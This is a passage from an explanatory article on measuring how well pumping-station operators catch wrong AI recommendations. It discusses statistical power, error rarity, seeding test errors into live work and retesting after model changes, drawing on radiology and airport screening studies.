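The table also assumes independent judgments, but one operator's judgments tend to resemble each other. If ten operators each judge 30 errors, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent judgments by dividing the total by 1 + (30 − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same operator. Even if ρ is 0.05, the 300 judgments provide about as much information as 122 independent ones. Testing more operators on fewer cases each gives better evidence for the same effort.

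A small test can still show that review is clearly worthwhile. If operators catch 24 of 30 errors, the true catch rate is probably between 61% and 92%. Given the station's other figures, review is then worth between about 1,250 and 2,020 per recommendation. Comparing two displays takes far more data. The station would need about 290 independent judgments of wrong advice with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 70%.

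### Errors are easier to miss when they are rare

Testers can save time by making half of the recommendations wrong, but reviewers look harder for errors when they see that many. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%.

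The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, which may account for some of the gap. But laboratory work supports the idea that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. At the station, a fall in the catch rate from 88% to 70% would cost 450 per recommendation.

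A test with a realistic error rate takes much longer. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, 30 seeded errors must be mixed with 570 correct recommendations, and reviewing all 600 at five minutes each would take the operators 50 hours. With 300 errors, it would take 500 hours. The station could compare displays in sessions with many errors, then run a smaller test at the realistic rate to see how far the catch rate falls.

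### Seeding errors in live work

Airports already test screeners with seeded errors during real work. Their X-ray software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto passengers' bags, and a message afterwards identifies the image as a test. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of the images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

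Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of these images from one airport and found flaws or implausible scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of them. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for bags. If screeners can recognise a fake by its flaws, their detection rate is a weaker measure of how well they detect real threats. Operators could similarly learn to recognise seeded recommendations by a pattern, such as always arriving exactly on the hour.

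Evans and colleagues obtained ethics board approval and written consent from the radiologists, who knew about the study but not which cases belonged to it. The researchers used fictitious identities and kept the test cases out of official reports. They added these cases to the workload without changing real patients' cases, so no patient's care depended on a radiologist spotting a planted error.

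A pumping station is harder to protect because an operator who believes a seeded recommendation may walk to the panel and stop the pump by hand, even if the software has disabled the button. Live tests should therefore use only advice that would do little harm if followed, such as advice to move an inspection to the wrong day. The software should reveal the test as soon as the operator decides, and cancel it if a real alarm sounds. Operators may also dismiss a real warning as a test, so the station needs a firm rule that they treat every recommendation as real. If managers use the results to punish individuals, operators may protect themselves by rejecting more good advice.

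More dangerous errors, such as advice to keep running a pump that is about to fail, should be tested in a simulator. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* argues for the same separation in hospitals, where early tests of AI tools inside live patient records can endanger the data. The simulation should run in real time. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of AI diagnostic advice have used fixed written cases, whereas its own participants received suggestions during a simulated consultation. In the pump test, the bearing could keep heating up while the operator reads, and a second alarm could interrupt her. She will still know that no real pump is at risk, so a few harmless live tests would help check whether she is as careful on an ordinary shift.

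Seeding may make operators more careful. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a rare letter among similar ones. The students missed fewer targets when the researchers scattered extra trials with known targets through the task, but this helped mainly with targets like those in the extra trials. A station that seeds only wrong readings might therefore do little to help its operators notice missing exceptions. A catch rate measured during seeding may also fall once seeding stops.

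### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the model, sources and screen that the operators used, so the station should retest whenever one of these changes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends periodically measuring what share of seeded faults reviewers catch, including how many they catch without help from the AI.

A new model may make different mistakes or give more convincing reasons for them. If it makes fewer mistakes, operators may become less alert. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to 1%. With a catch rate of 80%, review would be worth only about 102 per recommendation. If the rarity of errors lowered the catch rate to 70%, review would be worth 52. The upgrade would still be an improvement overall, but the station would have to consider whether that review was a good use of its operators' time.

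When a source changes, testers have to check their answer key before they reuse cases. With a key written under revision 4, they would count rejecting the stop as a mistake. Operators may also remember old cases, so the station should keep some that they have never seen.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial introduced both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. If the station wanted to add a traffic light to the pump display, it could test the light by itself and include some deliberate errors for which the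 light is green.
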